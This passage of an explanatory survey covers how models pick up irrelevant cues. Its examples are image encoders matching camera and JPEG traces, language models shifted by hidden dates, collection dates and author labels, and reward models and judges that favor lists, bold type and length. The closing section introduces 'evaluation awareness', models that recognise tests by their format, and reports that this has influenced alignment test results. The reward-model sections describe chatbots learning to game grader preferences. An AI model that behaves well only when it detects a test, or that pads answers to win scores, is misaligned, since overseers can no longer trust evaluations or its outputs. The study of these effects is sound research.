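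Ramos and colleagues, who identified camera manufacturers from masked photographs, also tested whether such traces affect image search. They photographed 730 objects and scenes twice under the same conditions, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Each encoder received one photograph and had to find the other one of the same scene among pictures of different scenes. Some encoders were nearly perfect when the pictures of different scenes came from a different type of camera than the query, but the success rate could fall below 85% when they came from the same type. The scenes were the same in both tests, so the encoders were partly matching cameras instead of subjects.

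The effect was strongest in encoders trained on captions. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) suspected that it arises because encoders learn traces of camera settings that help to predict the caption or label. People photograph different subjects in different ways, so these settings carry some information about an image's content. In a large collection of captioned web images, for example, pictures of football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

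To test this, they recompressed ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of object, with 22 different JPEG settings. They randomly assigned each class one setting, then varied how many of its images had that setting, from none to all. The remaining images had random settings. Even when all of a class's images had its assigned setting, the setting alone couldn't identify the class, because about 45 classes shared each one.

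The researchers trained a new network on each version. As the link became stronger, the networks encoded more information about JPEG settings. They also encoded more about resizing, camera manufacturer and lens aperture, which the researchers had not linked to the classes. Weak links did not noticeably change accuracy on ordinary test images, but strong ones reduced it. Accuracy rose on test images with the same artificial link, much as the pneumonia scores did on X-rays pooled from two hospitals with unequal disease rates.

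The researchers measured how much the format interfered with recognition by classifying each test image from its most similar training images. In one version, training images of the correct class shared the test image's JPEG setting and all the others had a different one. The other version reversed this. The gap in accuracy between the two versions grew with the strength of the link in training, so the networks relied on the settings as well as encoding them.

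In a second experiment, the researchers selected three sets of 6.4 million captioned photographs in which the natural link between subject and camera settings was strong, average or weak. Networks trained on the strongly linked set were worse at recognizing objects and more easily affected by the type of camera. The probe results were less clear.

### Reducing the sensitivity

Stojnić and colleagues tried two remedies on a network trained on ordinary ImageNet images. One was to randomly recolor, blur or gray the training images, which makes fine traces less reliable. The other was to add a correction layer to the finished network. They trained this layer against a classifier trained to identify JPEG settings, so that the classifier would fail while the rest of the representation stayed much the same. The table's gaps are in percentage points, and the camera-type gap comes from the paired-photograph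 search.

| Remedy | Accuracy on ImageNet | JPEG gap | Resizing gap | Camera gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Varied training images | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Correction layer | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | 76.5% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The two remedies together nearly eliminated the JPEG gap and cut the camera gap by more than half, but they lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. The initial gaps were modest, so whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the images will vary in use. Varying the training images also improved accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of picture, such as sketches, where it rose from 26.4% to 30.0%. When the researchers added correction layers to widely used encoders, ordinary accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. Performance on unfamiliar images often improved too, but it sometimes fell for encoders that had not been very sensitive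 to begin with.

The correction layer was trained only on JPEG settings, yet it also reduced sensitivity to resizing and cameras. The opposite happened with the knee X-rays, where a network that could no longer use one cue relied more on others. Correcting for JPEG settings probably reduces sensitivity to resizing and cameras because all three leave traces in the same fine detail.

### When the trace is the evidence

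Sensitivity to fine traces can interfere with object recognition, but an encoder that ignores them all would be a poor choice for detecting generated images. Those traces may be the only visible difference from a photograph. Stojnić and colleagues used their ImageNet networks as detectors and found that the ones most sensitive to JPEG did noticeably better. The network trained on ordinary ImageNet averaged 57.3% across 19 test sets, where guessing would give 50%.

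The size of this benefit is uncertain because the test followed an earlier study by Ojha and others, whose dataset is one of the six in which Grommelt and colleagues found JPEG photographs and PNG fakes. A network that is highly sensitive to JPEG might do well on such data by recognizing compressed files. Repeating the test with matched formats would show how much of the advantage comes from traces of the generators.

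Image generators may also imitate the processing traces in real photographs. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks entirely on Stable Diffusion images, all saved with the same JPEG settings. These networks were about as sensitive to JPEG and resizing as networks trained on real photographs, which suggests that Stable Diffusion had reproduced links between subjects and processing traces from its own training data.

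## Language models that respond to dates and source labels in the prompt

The cues that mislead image models are often too faint for a person to notice. With a chatbot, the cue can be plain text in a part of the input that the user never sees. The company running the chatbot adds a *system prompt* before the user's first message. It contains instructions and often data such as today's date, which the model needs to work out how many days remain until a deadline.

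Researchers who call a model from their own software may not know that the prompt includes the date. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, left the system prompt empty and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 could still give the date. Qwen3, an openly available model, could too when accessed through a service called OpenRouter. With other open models, including Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS, the date comes from the default *chat template*, which assembles the parts of the prompt before the model receives them.

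It is less clear how often operators add the user's location. *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (Col and Chan, 2026) describes the practice as frequent, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no evidence of it in the models and services they examined.

### A score that depends on the day

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested nine open models with each date of 2024 in the system prompt, keeping everything else the same. Repeated runs with the same date gave identical answers. They used a language model to check that none of the questions depended on the date.

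| Task | Average gap between worst and best date | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 2.5 points | 6.1 points |
| Arithmetic word problems | 7.8 points | 14.4 points |
| Writing Python functions | 4.8 points | 7.3 points |

The largest multiple-choice gap was 12 questions out of 198 on GPQA, a difficult science test. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the top two models swapped places in the ranking when the date changed from June 26 to June 27.

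These gaps are between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring dates in a year, so they overstate the difference between two ordinary days. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the gap on MMLU was 2.1 points, but the standard deviation across dates was only about half a point. Small test sets also exaggerate extremes. Most of the arithmetic gaps are whole multiples of 1/132, which suggests that the researchers used about a tenth of the 1,319 available problems. Each changed answer would then move the score by about three quarters of a point.

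No date gave consistently higher accuracy, and accuracy showed no common trend over the year. Two models were both above or both below their own yearly averages on only 51% of dates, where chance would give 50%, so dates that helped one model did not tend to help the other. Agreement was also close to chance when one model was tested on two sets of questions. With no date in the prompt, accuracy was within the range that the dates produced.

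The models are therefore sensitive to the date without following any rule about it. A language model calculates a probability for each possible answer from the whole prompt, so any change to the prompt shifts those probabilities slightly. If a model gives option A a probability of 41% and option B 40%, a different date might make B the more probable answer, and whether that helps depends on which option is correct. The answers that changed were mostly uncertain ones. Llama 3.1 8B gave its chosen option an average probability of 42% on questions where its answer varied with the date, compared with 84% where it didn't. But low confidence isn't a reliable warning in every model, because Gemma 3 4B averaged 89% even on answers that changed.

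The hidden date changes individual answers, although the effect of any one date is close to zero when averaged over many questions. The date is not a shortcut, because it is not a proxy for the answer as the hospital was in the pneumonia study.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the gap between dates widened when they asked Llama 3.1 8B for a *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, on MMLU. The date affected the first few words of the reasoning, and because each later word depended on the earlier ones, small differences grew into different conclusions. Showing the models five solved examples barely changed the gap, leaving an average of 2.3 points on multiple-choice questions.

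The researchers also compared the effect of the date with that of other factors that should not matter, again using Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy as a share of average accuracy.

| What they changed | Variation in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Date | 0.78% |
| Wording of the system prompt | 0.78% |
| Order of the answer options | 0.75% |
| Batch size (how many questions the computer processes together) | 0.61% |
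| Numerical precision | 0.52% |
| Type of graphics processor | 0.48% |

The last two figures come from only three settings each, so the small differences in the table mean little. The date had about the same effect as rewording the system prompt, which suggests that the model reacts to any change in that prompt. The date is troublesome because it changes every day without anyone deciding to change it.

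GPT-5.1's scores varied as well, by up to 4 points on GPQA between December 3 and 9, 2025. Two runs on the same day always gave identical scores, so randomness within a day doesn't explain the variation. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the open models, because OpenAI could have changed something else from one day to the next.

### When the date points to an answer

Some dates push answers in a predictable direction. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa, and colleagues (2026) gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page and asked about a fact that had changed between them. Each version had a revision timestamp, which records when someone edited the text, and a collection date, which records when someone downloaded it. Downloading an old page today doesn't make its contents newer, so the collection date should not affect the answer.

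One question was which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for on July 16, 2025.

| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Revision timestamp | August 30, 2024 | July 8, 2025 |
| Team | Columbus Blue Jackets | Boston Bruins |
| Collection date, first test | July 17, 2025 | July 16, 2025 |
| Collection date, second test | July 16, 2025 | July 17, 2025 |

The right answer is the Boston Bruins in both tests. But across 595 pages, when the older version was given the collection date that matched the question, the share of exactly correct answers fell by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points in five open models. Qwen2.5-72B's share fell from 77.1% to 28.3%. The models mostly switched to the outdated answer.

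On 128 other pages, the researchers told the models not to choose a version by its collection date. The loss was still 37.9 to 50.8 points, nearly the same as without the instruction. When the people and companies were invented, so the models could remember nothing about them, the loss was 92 to 96 points.

Accuracy still fell by 29.0 to 39.6 points when the researchers used the day of the question and the day before it. The matching date was then the later of the two, so the models weren't simply choosing the page collected first. The effect also remained when the question used the name of the month and the page used only numbers. But swapping two dates that were months after the question changed accuracy by at most 6.2 points. The models seem to treat a collection date at or very near the date in the question as a sign that the text describes that moment. The experiment doesn't show what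 happens inside the models to produce this behavior.

Reasoning helped here, reducing the loss in Qwen3.5-35B from 30.1 points to 11.1, perhaps because a model can work out which version was current on a given day but has nothing to work out about the date in a system prompt. Reasoning didn't reliably prevent large losses, though, as another reasoning model, Nemotron-3-Nano, lost 51.8 points.

Two commercial models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, lost at most 2.3 points on the same 128 pages, a drop statistically indistinguishable from zero. Without the pages, they answered at most 22% of the questions correctly, so they were not relying on memory. On the invented records at a low reasoning setting, Claude Fable 5.1 lost 14.1 points, mainly because it wrote longer answers that no longer matched the reference exactly. All but one of its 256 answers still included the correct fact. Both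 models always reason to some extent, so it is unclear from this comparison whether reasoning or something else protects them.

The swapped dates were artificial. Web-scraping services such as Diffbot and Firecrawl return collection dates, but Oh and colleagues did not measure how often developers pass them to a model. When they showed the models the real collection date, which was the same for both versions, accuracy was 3.5 to 15.2 points lower than with no collection date. The difference was statistically clear in three of the five open models.

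Publication dates may have a similar effect on search results. In many search systems, a fast program finds 100 passages and a language model then sorts them by relevance, a step called reranking. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) added invented publication dates to passages that seven models had already ranked. The dates increased by one year per passage, from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the last. When the models ranked the list again, the average publication year in the top ten rose by 0.8 to 4.8 years, and one passage moved 95 places.

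A complete reversal of the list would have made the top ten 90 years newer, so the dates were far from fully determining the ranking. The test is also flawed because the top ten began with the oldest dates, so any reshuffling would have made it newer. The researchers report no second ranking without dates for comparison.

In a simpler test, the researchers gave four of the models pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. They put a 1980 date on the passage the model had preferred and a 2025 date on the other. The share of pairs in which the model then changed its choice ranged from 8.9% (Qwen2.5-72B) to 25.2% (Llama 3 8B). Some of these changes may reflect the same instability that the hidden date causes. To separate that instability from a preference for newer dates, the researchers could have put the 2025 date on the preferred passage and counted how often the choice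 still changed.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) had six language models choose the better of two texts, once with the first labeled as written in 2025 and the second in 1950, and once with the labels swapped. When comparing explanations of everyday questions, GPT-4o chose the first text 30 percentage points more often when it had the 2025 label. With short stories, the shift ranged from 9 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 71 for Claude 3 Haiku. These shifts consistently favored the newer label, which mere instability would not do, so they are better evidence of a preference for recent text. But these are older models, and Oh and colleagues found small effects in two newer ones, so current models may not behave the same way.

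### The same text under another name

Marioriyad and colleagues used the same method to test whether models judge a text by its supposed author. With the explanations, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3 70B chose a text 6 or 7 points more often when its label named a human instead of a language model. With stories, the shift ranged from 7 to 45 points across all six models. An "expert" label affected GPT-4o more than a "human" label. Labels for the author's gender and ethnicity had small effects with no consistent direction.

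Nationality can matter much more on political topics. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and a Mistral model write 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. Depending on the condition, the prompt named no author, a language model, or a person whose nationality was sometimes given.

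When no author was named, average agreement with the statements was above 90%, regardless of which model had written them. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement by 6.2 points overall and by 24.4 points on politics and international relations. On those topics, Grok 2's agreement fell by 14.2 points and o3-mini's by 2.6 points. The Mistral model's agreement fell by 4.5 points, but this drop was not statistically significant.

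Individual examples suggest why source labels change a model's ratings. DeepSeek Reasoner rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to a person from China. Its explanation was that a Chinese person should support the government's position that Taiwan is part of China. Grok 2 rated a defense of publicly funded healthcare at 95%, but at 0% when it was attributed to an American, because the proposal did not match the American system.

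Germani and Spitale conclude that the models compare a statement with the views they expect from someone of that nationality. In effect, the rating instead measures whether the statement is typical of its author. This account fits both the American and the Chinese examples. General hostility to Chinese authors would not explain why DeepSeek Reasoner agreed slightly more with statements about the war in Gaza when they were attributed to a Chinese person. The researchers also say that developers may have trained the models to follow official positions on sensitive subjects.

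A source label can also determine which of two conflicting claims a model favors. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about a detail of an invented person, product or place, such as a person's date of birth. They then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how the probability of each answer changed. The models generally favored a government agency over a newspaper, and both over a private individual or a social media account. But when the table from a social media account appeared twice, every model favored it over the government agency's, although the second copy added no evidence.

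### Using a source without mentioning it

These results seem to conflict with *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović, 2026), which concludes that models can't use source information. The researchers gave four models retrieved facts with several kinds of metadata, including each fact's source and the period in which it was true. They then examined the reasoning that three of the models wrote before answering. GPT-4.1-mini referred to dates in about half of its answers and to sources in none. When told to cite the source of every claim, it did so in only 3%. The figures for the other two models were similar, at no more than 6% for sources.

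But a count of what models mention can't show what changes their answers. Marioriyad and colleagues measured both for the same decisions. The human and machine labels shifted the judges' choices, but the judges mentioned those labels in at most 2% of their explanations. Conversely, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations on everyday questions, although the label had no consistent effect on its choices.

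In Zerhoudi and colleagues' tests, source details also had a small effect on the answers, even though the reasoning never mentioned them. On questions that required combining several facts, adding these details raised the score by 0.049 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers attribute about 60% of this gain to the source details and the rest to the removal of a distracting identification number.

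The findings are therefore compatible, but the size of the effect depends on the task. In the experiment with conflicting tables, the source was the only basis for choosing between two equally plausible facts, whereas ordinary retrieved documents give a model much more information to use. Zerhoudi and colleagues also did not swap source names while keeping the facts the same, so their study can't show how much a respected name would change an answer. Models do sometimes mention sources, as when DeepSeek Reasoner gave the author's nationality as its reason.

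### A country that appears uninvited

A user's location can change what a model writes even when the request has nothing to do with geography. Col and Chan gave five models 100 open-ended requests, repeating each one with 193 different countries as the user's location. Asked for a metaphor about time, Qwen3-8B wrote, "Time is a tide in Kiribati." Without a location, at most 0.04% of answers named the country being tested. The table shows how often answers named the country when the location was included.

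| Model | Location in the user's message | In the system prompt | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.3% | 21.6% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.2% | 12.5% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.0% | 3.8% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.1% | 6.7% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 9.3% | 12.2% | 10.3% |

The count mostly missed subtler references, such as the name of a city or a local custom. But one version of the system prompt told the model to "avoid being generic", which may have encouraged it to add local details.

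Col and Chan also replaced the country with the word "Unknown". In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the rate to between 0.5% and 2.9%, or 12 to 72 times the rate without a location. They conclude that the mere presence of a location field affects the output, and some answers support this, such as a story set "in the kingdom of Unknown". But the multiples are unreliable because the researchers counted every answer that contained "unknown", an ordinary English word, and compared the total with a count of country names.

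They tried to remove the habit by training two of the models to give the same neutral answer for every country, but the rate did not measurably change. Mentioning the user's country isn't always a fault, since someone asking for dinner ideas may welcome local dishes. In a preliminary test by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, changing the user's location also altered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU, about as much as changing the date did.

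### When a date or a source should count

One way to decide whether a label is relevant is to ask whether changing it alone would change the right answer. A date doesn't affect the answer to an arithmetic problem. For a question about a player's team, it matters when each fact was true, but not when someone downloaded the page. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that adding the periods in which facts were true raised scores by 0.22 on simple questions about who held a position at a given time. In one case, GPT-4.1-mini had contradictory passages about Peyton Manning's team in 2012 and chose the wrong one until it had the dates. The same kind of information did not help with questions that required following a sequence of events through a paragraph.

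A claim's source is useful evidence when a model can't otherwise check the claim. A civil registry is more likely than an anonymous account to have someone's date of birth right. The best source also depends on the subject, and *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that models favored a language-research conference for papers on language and a computer-vision conference for papers on vision. Schuster and colleagues don't recommend a fixed ranking of sources. They generally favor trusting institutions, but point out that interest groups can capture institutions and that marginalized people are sometimes more credible about their own situation. When the task is to judge how well someone has written or argued, the author's name should not count.

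What operators can do depends on which of these cases applies:

- **Benchmarks.** Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date from the chat template, or fixing one date and reporting it. A fixed date makes results repeatable, but since no date is neutral, testing on several dates would also show how much of a difference between two models is noise. A chatbot that answers questions about the present still needs the date.
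- **Documents that change over time.** A program can select the latest version from on or before the date in question, so that the model never sees the others. Oh and colleagues found that this raised accuracy on questions about the earlier date by 15.0 to 30.9 points compared with showing both versions without collection dates. It can go wrong when a later edit corrected an old mistake.
- **Grading.** Operators can remove the author's name and nationality before a model rates a text, although the text itself may still reveal them. Spitale goes further, telling the University of Zurich that language models should be "useful assistants, but never judges".
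- **Choosing products or sources.** Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, found that hiding where an item came from weakened models' preference for certain sources. Filling in missing information about the items also reduced it, which is the better option when the source is worth knowing.

Telling a model how to treat metadata is less dependable. The instruction to ignore collection dates had almost no effect, and an instruction to consider credibility and disregard repetition usually didn't restore the order of trust that Schuster and colleagues found. Instructions can even do harm. When Zerhoudi and colleagues told GPT-4.1-mini to weigh claims by their attached confidence scores, the model used those scores far more often, but its own score on the simple questions about dates fell by 0.19. It began to prefer outdated facts with high confidence scores to current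 ones with lower scores.

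## Reward models and automatic graders that favor formatting

A language model that favors certain authors affects the texts it grades. If developers use its grades to train another model, its preferences can spread to every answer the new model writes. Formatting is especially easy to exploit because a model can add headings, bullet points and bold type to any answer without knowing more about the subject.

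A *reward model* scores answers, and developers train chatbots to write answers that score highly. A language-model judge usually reads two answers and chooses the better one, often to compare chatbots.

### How a mild preference becomes a habit

To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same question, with a record of which answer a person or another model chose. They take a language model, replace its text output with a single number *r*, and train it to give the chosen answers higher scores. The Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, links scores to choices:

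P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when they differ by 1, and 88% when they differ by 2. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The formula does not separate content from layout. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from the data behind several open reward models. When only one of the two answers contained a list, annotators had chosen the one with the list 65.5% of the time. If the answers were otherwise equally good, a reward model would match this rate by giving lists a bonus of ln(0.655 / 0.345), or about 0.64. That bonus would raise the win rate of an answer whose content scores 1 point lower than its rival's from 27% to 41%.

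Training a chatbot on these scores can turn the mild preference into a near-universal habit. A common method rewards high scores but penalizes the chatbot for drifting from its original behavior. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), this method would ideally make each answer's new probability proportional to its old probability times e^(*r*/β), where *r* is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, a bonus of 0.64 multiplies the odds of a list by e^6.4, about 600. A chatbot that used lists in 20% of its answers would then use them in 99%, although annotators had chosen them only about two times in three. Real training usually stops short of this ideal but shifts the chatbot in the same direction.

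### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. Its leaderboard came from a Bradley–Terry model, which gave each chatbot a single strength score. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the group that ran the site, added four terms to this model for the differences between the two answers in length, lists, headers and bold type. It divided each difference by the two answers' total, so 20 extra tokens (words or parts of words) counted for more between short answers than between long ones.

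Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. Between two equally strong chatbots, one extra unit of length on the normalized scale would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 56%, while one extra unit of lists would raise it to 51%. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so much of the apparent preference for lists was associated with length.

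With all four terms included, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

The new ranking may not be correct because, as LMSYS points out, the analysis is observational. An answer that explains its reasoning may be both longer and better, so controlling for length may also discount some real quality. The site, now called Arena, later added a control for sentiment, which has the same limitation.

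### How little biased data it takes

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took answers containing a certain kind of formatting, removed it, and had graders compare the two versions, using 200 pairs for each kind. An unbiased grader would choose each version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold type 89.5% of the time, the one with emojis 87% and the one with lists 76%. An open reward model chose bold 95.5% of the time but emojis only 15%, roughly in line with the patterns in its training data.

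They then removed that formatting from the data, added a few pairs in which the formatted version was always preferred, and trained new reward models on the result.

| Share of biased pairs added | Bold version preferred | List version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The full dataset had 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% was at most about 100. So few pairs can have a large effect because the rest of the data contains no information about lists, and the added pairs are all consistent with one another.

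When Zhang and colleagues trained chatbots with these reward models, the chatbots used more bold type and lists. The increase was greatest when the chatbot kept writing new answers for the reward model to score, since each round gave it another chance to find what scored well. Even the reward model with no added pairs led one chatbot to use more formatting.

### Graders and people on the same pairs

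A strong preference for formatting is reasonable if readers share it. Lists can make instructions easier to follow, and headings help people find their place. To test whether readers do share the preference, researchers need human choices on the same pairs of responses.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, presented the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold type. Two people and five language-model judges compared 30 of these pairs. Soumik also tested the judges on 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, and on 25 in which one answer was complete and the other had about 60% of its text removed.

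| Grader | Chose markdown | Preference for padding, in points | Chose the complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | +40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | +24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | −12 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | +44 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | −4 | 96% |
| Two people | 57% | not tested | not tested |

The preference for padding is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

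Four of the five judges chose markdown much more often than the two people did. But the human figure has a margin of error of about 13 points, the two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, and one of them was Soumik.

Bharadwaj and colleagues had more human data, and it supports the objection. They used a language model to rewrite 100 answers twice, once with more list formatting and once without, so that both versions had gone through the same process. Three people judged each pair. The reward models favored the list version 89.5% of the time, but their choices differed from the human majority's on only about 15% of pairs, so the majority must have preferred the list version in roughly three quarters of pairs or more.

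Majority votes make a mild preference look stronger. If each person chose the list 70% of the time, a majority of three would choose it 78% of the time. This explains part of the difference between the two studies, but probably not all of it. The larger study is better evidence that people often like lists, at least in answers to the short questions it used.

Bharadwaj and colleagues made answers longer with redundant phrases, which added little for the reader. The models preferred the wordier version in 60.1% of pairs, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority more often over length than over lists.

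### Useful structure or decoration

The preference for markdown also depends on the subject of the question. In Soumik's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time for mathematics. For creative writing, Gemini's preference was much weaker and Claude had none. As Soumik acknowledges, we would expect this pattern if the judges were partly responding to real usefulness, so a preference for structure is not necessarily a bias.

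Neither study establishes how much the formatting helps, because both measured which answer people preferred, not what they understood. A stronger test would give each version to different readers and measure how quickly and accurately they could use the information.

Counting formatting features can't show which ones are useful and which are decorative. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters and counts paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. Such counts are quick and repeatable, but a bold safety warning counts the same as a bold greeting.

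Soumik's two length tests better distinguish a preference for content from a preference for length. A judge that prefers complete answers to truncated ones, but doesn't prefer padded answers to concise ones, is responding to content. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o did this, while the other three judges preferred complete answers but also favored padded ones. The study had no equivalent test for formatting, such as comparing sensible headings with randomly placed ones.

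Another approach is to use questions with a known answer. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem alongside a correct one, which was either concise (171 words on average) or wordy (477 words). A grader shouldn't choose a wrong answer because the correct one is long, even if it may reasonably prefer brevity otherwise. An older reward model favored wordy answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, chose the wrong answer more often when the correct one was wordy.

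*RewardExplainer* (2026) counts a feature as a possible bias only if the reward model's preference between a pair of responses differs from people's, and editing the feature in both directions supports it as the explanation. A preference for lists would not count if readers shared it.

### Repairs and their side effects

The crudest fix is to delete every formatted example. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, they lost 57% of their training pairs, and the resulting reward model was worse at choosing good answers. They had more success with a reward model that produces two scores, one trained to track the amount of formatting and the other trained not to, so that developers can discard the formatting score. In the best versions, the preference for bold fell from 89% to about 53% and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 54%, with little or no loss of accuracy on other tests.

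Bharadwaj and colleagues added counterfactual pairs to the training data. They rewrote answers that annotators had rejected, adding a feature such as padding or lists, and still labeled them as rejected. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 3.4 points for length and by 22.8 points for vague answers. For lists it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the models had already matched people's preferences and the new pairs trained them to penalize lists. Adding the feature equally often to chosen and rejected answers might teach a model to ignore it.

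Other repairs change the reward model's internal state. Fein and colleagues subtracted the average state for concise correct answers from the average for wordy ones to get a direction that represents wordiness. They then removed that direction from the state before the model calculated its score. This reduced length bias in both the older and newer models without lowering their accuracy. It did not work well for more complex preferences, such as favoring the style of a particular language model.

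*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) makes a reward model's features easier to inspect. A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The reward model's score is a weighted sum of these features, so a developer can read a description of a feature and change its weight. The model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, slightly higher than any model they compared it with. They demonstrated this control on a safety feature, not on formatting. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a similar network to find superficial features, including length and confidence, and edits only the final scoring step. Across five reward models, it raised results on three benchmarks by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points.

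Changing the prompt can reduce a language-model judge's bias toward formatting. Asking for step-by-step analysis before the verdict reduced Claude Sonnet 4's preference for markdown from 68 points to 49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 76 to 60. A more elaborate method, which added a scoring guide and showed each pair in both orders, raised Claude's agreement with human choices on another benchmark from 58.0% to 69.5%. But Claude's preference for markdown rose to 73 points with this method, so better agreement with people doesn't prove that a judge is less biased.

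Correcting one bias can also create another problem. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small chatbot with a current reward model and subtracted points for length. The average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady. But accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the chatbot's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. The same training without the length penalty caused neither the drop in accuracy nor the rise in confidence. A likely reason is that expressions of doubt make answers longer, and reward models already tend to favor confident answers. The network trained on knee X-rays switched cues in a similar way.

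Ordinary tests of a reward model would not detect this, because they use a fixed set of answers and not the ones a chatbot learns to write. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published correction that had cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 across a whole test set. But the comparisons that matter in training are between answers to the same question, and in those, four newer reward models favored shorter answers after the correction. In three of the four, length had a stronger influence than before.

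A review of 30 published repairs to reward models found that none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another. The review recommends using the repaired reward model to train a chatbot, or to select its best answers, and then checking the resulting answers for at least length, confidence and flattery, as well as correctness.

### Graders in late 2026

The newest language-model judges resist some older biases, but there is less evidence about formatting. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested seven language-model judges, five of them from 2026, and eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each option without writing text. The 2026 judges almost never changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places, but answer order biased all eight typed models. Rewriting the better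 answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical typed model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

The typed models are 37 times cheaper than the 2026 judges, so developers may use them widely despite these weaknesses. The tests included padding but not lists, headings or bold type, so it is unclear whether newer models share the strong preference for markdown of Soumik's judges, which were models from 2025 or earlier.

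In July 2026, Arena began ranking chatbots with reward models based on millions of its users' preferences, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026). Votes on the site favored longer answers in 2024, and reward models can learn that preference unless their developers correct for it. Earlier in July, Arena had added a ranking that also takes factual accuracy into account. A chatbot that does much better on the reward-model ranking than on the one that includes accuracy may owe some of its position to style.

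## Models that tell a test from real use by its format

Developers run most of their safety tests before they release a language model and expect it to behave the same way afterwards. But tests often look different from real use. Many consist of multiple-choice questions with four lettered options, which few people type into a chatbot. A model can learn to use that layout as a cue, just as the hip-fracture network learned to use the scanner.

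*Evaluation awareness* means that a model represents or states that it is in a test, without implying that the model is conscious. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of tests of whether models behave as intended. If good behavior depends on cues that only tests contain, a good result is weak evidence of how the model will behave in use.

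Researchers can measure evaluation awareness by asking a model whether a conversation is a test, by checking whether its output mentions testing, or by training a probe on its internal state. These methods can give different results.

### Asking the model

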